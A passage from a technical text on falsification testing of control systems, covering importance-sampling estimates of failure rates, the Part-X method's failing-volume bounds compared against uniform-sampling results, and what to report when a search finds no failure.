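A low growth rate is also ambiguous. It may mean that the search has reached everything it can, or that CMA-ES has shrunk into one basin and keeps sampling the same place. On a grid of $10^{10}$ cells, each new sample adds at most one ten-billionth to the fraction visited, so growth is close to zero from the first simulation.

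### From failures to a probability

When a search does find failures, importance sampling can turn them into an estimate of how often the system fails. The tester draws samples from a distribution $q(x)$ that makes failures more common, then weights each failure by how much $q$ exaggerated its probability:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{c(x_i) < \epsilon\}$$

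Suppose strong gusts occur in 0.1% of real flights, but the tester simulates them in half of 1,000 runs. Each failure in a strong gust has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If 100 of the runs fail, all in strong gusts, the estimated failure rate is 0.02%, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. Plain sampling would need about 555,000 runs to be as precise.

The estimate can be unreliable if $q$ makes some failures too rare. A failure in normal wind would have a weight of about 2, so a single one would raise the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. Corso and colleagues note that large weights are a sign of a poor $q$, and describe remedies such as limiting the weights or combining the result with an estimate from plain random sampling. If $q$ never samples one kind of failure, the estimate is too low, and this can't be detected from the weights. Importance sampling also can't help when the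 search finds no failures, because the estimate is then zero.

### Part-X

Part-X tries to estimate the failing volume even when it finds no failure. It divides the input space into smaller boxes and decides which of them look safe:

1. Simulate some inputs spread across the box, then more inputs chosen by Bayesian optimisation.
2. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each region. At many points in the region, calculate a range that should contain the cost.
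3. Classify the region as satisfying the requirement if even the low ends of these ranges are above zero, and as violating it if even the high ends are below zero.
4. Cut each undecided region in half across a randomly chosen input, and repeat.
5. Keep adding some simulations to classified regions, and reopen a region if the new results contradict its label.

The program stops when it runs out of simulations or has no region left to cut. It then uses the Gaussian processes to estimate the fraction of the box that fails.

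The method comes with a proof that limits the misclassified volume. The proof assumes that the cost is smooth within regions and that the settings of the Gaussian processes are known, although in practice the program estimates them. The limit is also weak with realistic budgets. For a region with $n$ simulations, the proof uses an error term of at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 40 simulations, this is 0.28. The guarantee multiplies one minus this term over all classified regions, so with ten such regions it holds with a probability that the proof puts at only 4% or less. Getting the term down to 0.01 would take about 1,900 simulations in every region.

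The published 95% bounds for the F-16 come from the variation between repeated runs of Part-X. They measure how closely the runs agree and would not reflect an error that all the runs share.

Part-X did well on the F-16, which has only three inputs. With a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, it estimated that 0.0687% of inputs fail, close to the 0.0679% estimated from 250,000 uniform samples. At 2,338.4 feet, another 250,000 uniform samples found no failure, but Part-X found one in 4 of 50 runs of 5,000 simulations each. A failing region therefore existed, although the uniform samples had correctly indicated that less than about 0.0012% of inputs fail.

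### Checking the volume bounds against other tools

Khandait and colleagues report Part-X's bounds for the competition without analysing them in depth. In several cases the lower and upper bounds are both zero, which would mean that nothing in the box fails. Other results from the same competition can test this, provided the methods searched the same inputs.

*Inside the Box* (Khandait, 2022), a master's thesis, had already published the same Part-X figures alongside the uniform sampling runs, using the same control points for both. The uniform runs in the 2026 table are also the ones from the thesis. The thesis allowed 2,000 simulations per run and reports four successes on AT54 in the first format. Stopping those runs at 1,500 simulations leaves three successes, as in the 2026 table.

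The last column below gives a rough estimate of the failing share by dividing the number of failures that uniform sampling found in the thesis by the number of simulations it used.

| Requirement | Format | Part-X's upper bound | Part-X runs that found a failure | Share from uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT52 | Second | 0 | 10 of 10 | 1.3% |
| CCx | First | 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.11% |
| CCx | Second | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.07% |
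| AT54 | First | 0.0036% | 3 of 10 | 0.024% |
| AT51 | First | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0.005% |
| CC4 | Both | 0 | 0 of 10 | none found |

The first three rows are self-contradictory, because Part-X found failures in spaces where it estimates the failing volume to be zero. On AT54, an upper bound of 0.0036% gives a run of 1,500 uniform samples at most about a 5% chance of finding a failure. The chance that three or more of ten such runs find one is then at most about 1%.

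The CC4 result is harder to interpret because Part-X used 10 control points per input instead of the prescribed 20, so the failures that CRLFal and ForeSee found may lie outside the space that Part-X searched. A better comparison is with the other optimiser that Khandait tested, which used the same control points as Part-X and amounts to ordinary Bayesian optimisation on CC4. It broke CC4 in one of ten runs in the first format and three of ten in the second. The thesis prints a 20-second inner window for CC4 instead of the competition's five. This is probably a misprint, since the requirement would then extend 15 seconds past the end of the simulation. A longer window would also affect both methods equally.

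So the zero for CC4 is also wrong, even though uniform sampling found no failures in 20,000 simulations per format. Those samples only bound the failing share below 0.015%, which is consistent with the failures that Bayesian optimisation found.

Part-X probably makes these errors for two reasons. On the gear requirements, plateaus make its Gaussian processes overestimate the probability that a region is safe. On the five-car requirements, there are 20 inputs and too few simulations to divide the space properly. With at least 20 simulations in each region, a budget of 2,000 allows at most 100 regions, which Part-X reaches after halving the box six or seven times. In a typical region, at least 13 of the 20 inputs have therefore never been split. The map of regions can still suggest where to search next, but an upper bound of zero is not evidence of safety in problems like these.

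### What to report

A report on a fruitless search should let a reader judge what the search could have found. For the drone, the entries might look like this, with invented results for the search:

| Item | Drone team's entry |
|---|---|
| Budget | 200 uniform samples, 1,024 corners, 31,500 simulations chosen by CMA-ES |
| Input format | Five control points each for side wind and headwind, joined by straight lines |
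| Restarts | Six CMA-ES runs, with lowest margins between 0.30 and 0.34 metres |
| Lowest cost reached | 0.30 metres, with the input that produced it |
| Random sampling | No failures in 200, so under 1.5% of uniform inputs fail at 95% confidence |
| Coverage | For an average pair of inputs, the uniform samples visited 87% of a 10-by-10 grid |
| Planted failure | Found in 8 of 10 searches |

Readers can tell from the input format which failures the search could not have found, such as those caused by very short gusts. Coverage of all ten inputs at once would be close to zero, so coverage of pairs is more informative, but it can't rule out a failure that needs three particular settings together.

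When a search finds no failure, the lowest objective value it found still matters because it shows how close the system came to failing. In the F-16 experiments, the lowest height above the ground that Part-X found was 0.06 feet from a starting altitude of 2,338.5 feet, 11.6 feet from 2,350 and 61.7 feet from 2,400. The margin rises by about one foot for each extra foot of starting altitude, which puts the boundary between safe and unsafe starting altitudes near 2,338.44 feet. A single search that found no failure would not have shown this, so repeating a search while varying one condition can be more useful than running a longer search at one setting.

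Comparing the restarts helps to interpret the lowest cost found. If all six runs end near the same input with similar margins, another run will probably end there too. Six different endpoints with margins from 0.3 to 1.1 metres would suggest that a seventh run could easily find a lower margin.

A planted failure tests the whole set-up, including the simulator connection and the cost function. The easiest way to plant one is to tighten the requirement, say from 2 metres to 1.6, and check that the search reports a violation. This catches configuration errors, but the cost surface keeps its shape, so it doesn't test whether the search can find a different basin. To test that, a colleague can add a fault that weakens the controller's corrections under a particular combination of winds, without telling the team which combination. The fault can take effect gradually, to test whether the search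 follows a slope, or switch on suddenly, to test how widely it explores.

The success rate on planted failures helps a team interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose a search finds a certain kind of planted failure 80% of the time, and the team initially gave the real system a 50% chance of having a failure of that kind. One fruitless search lowers that probability to about 17%. The calculation applies only to failures about as easy to find as the planted ones.
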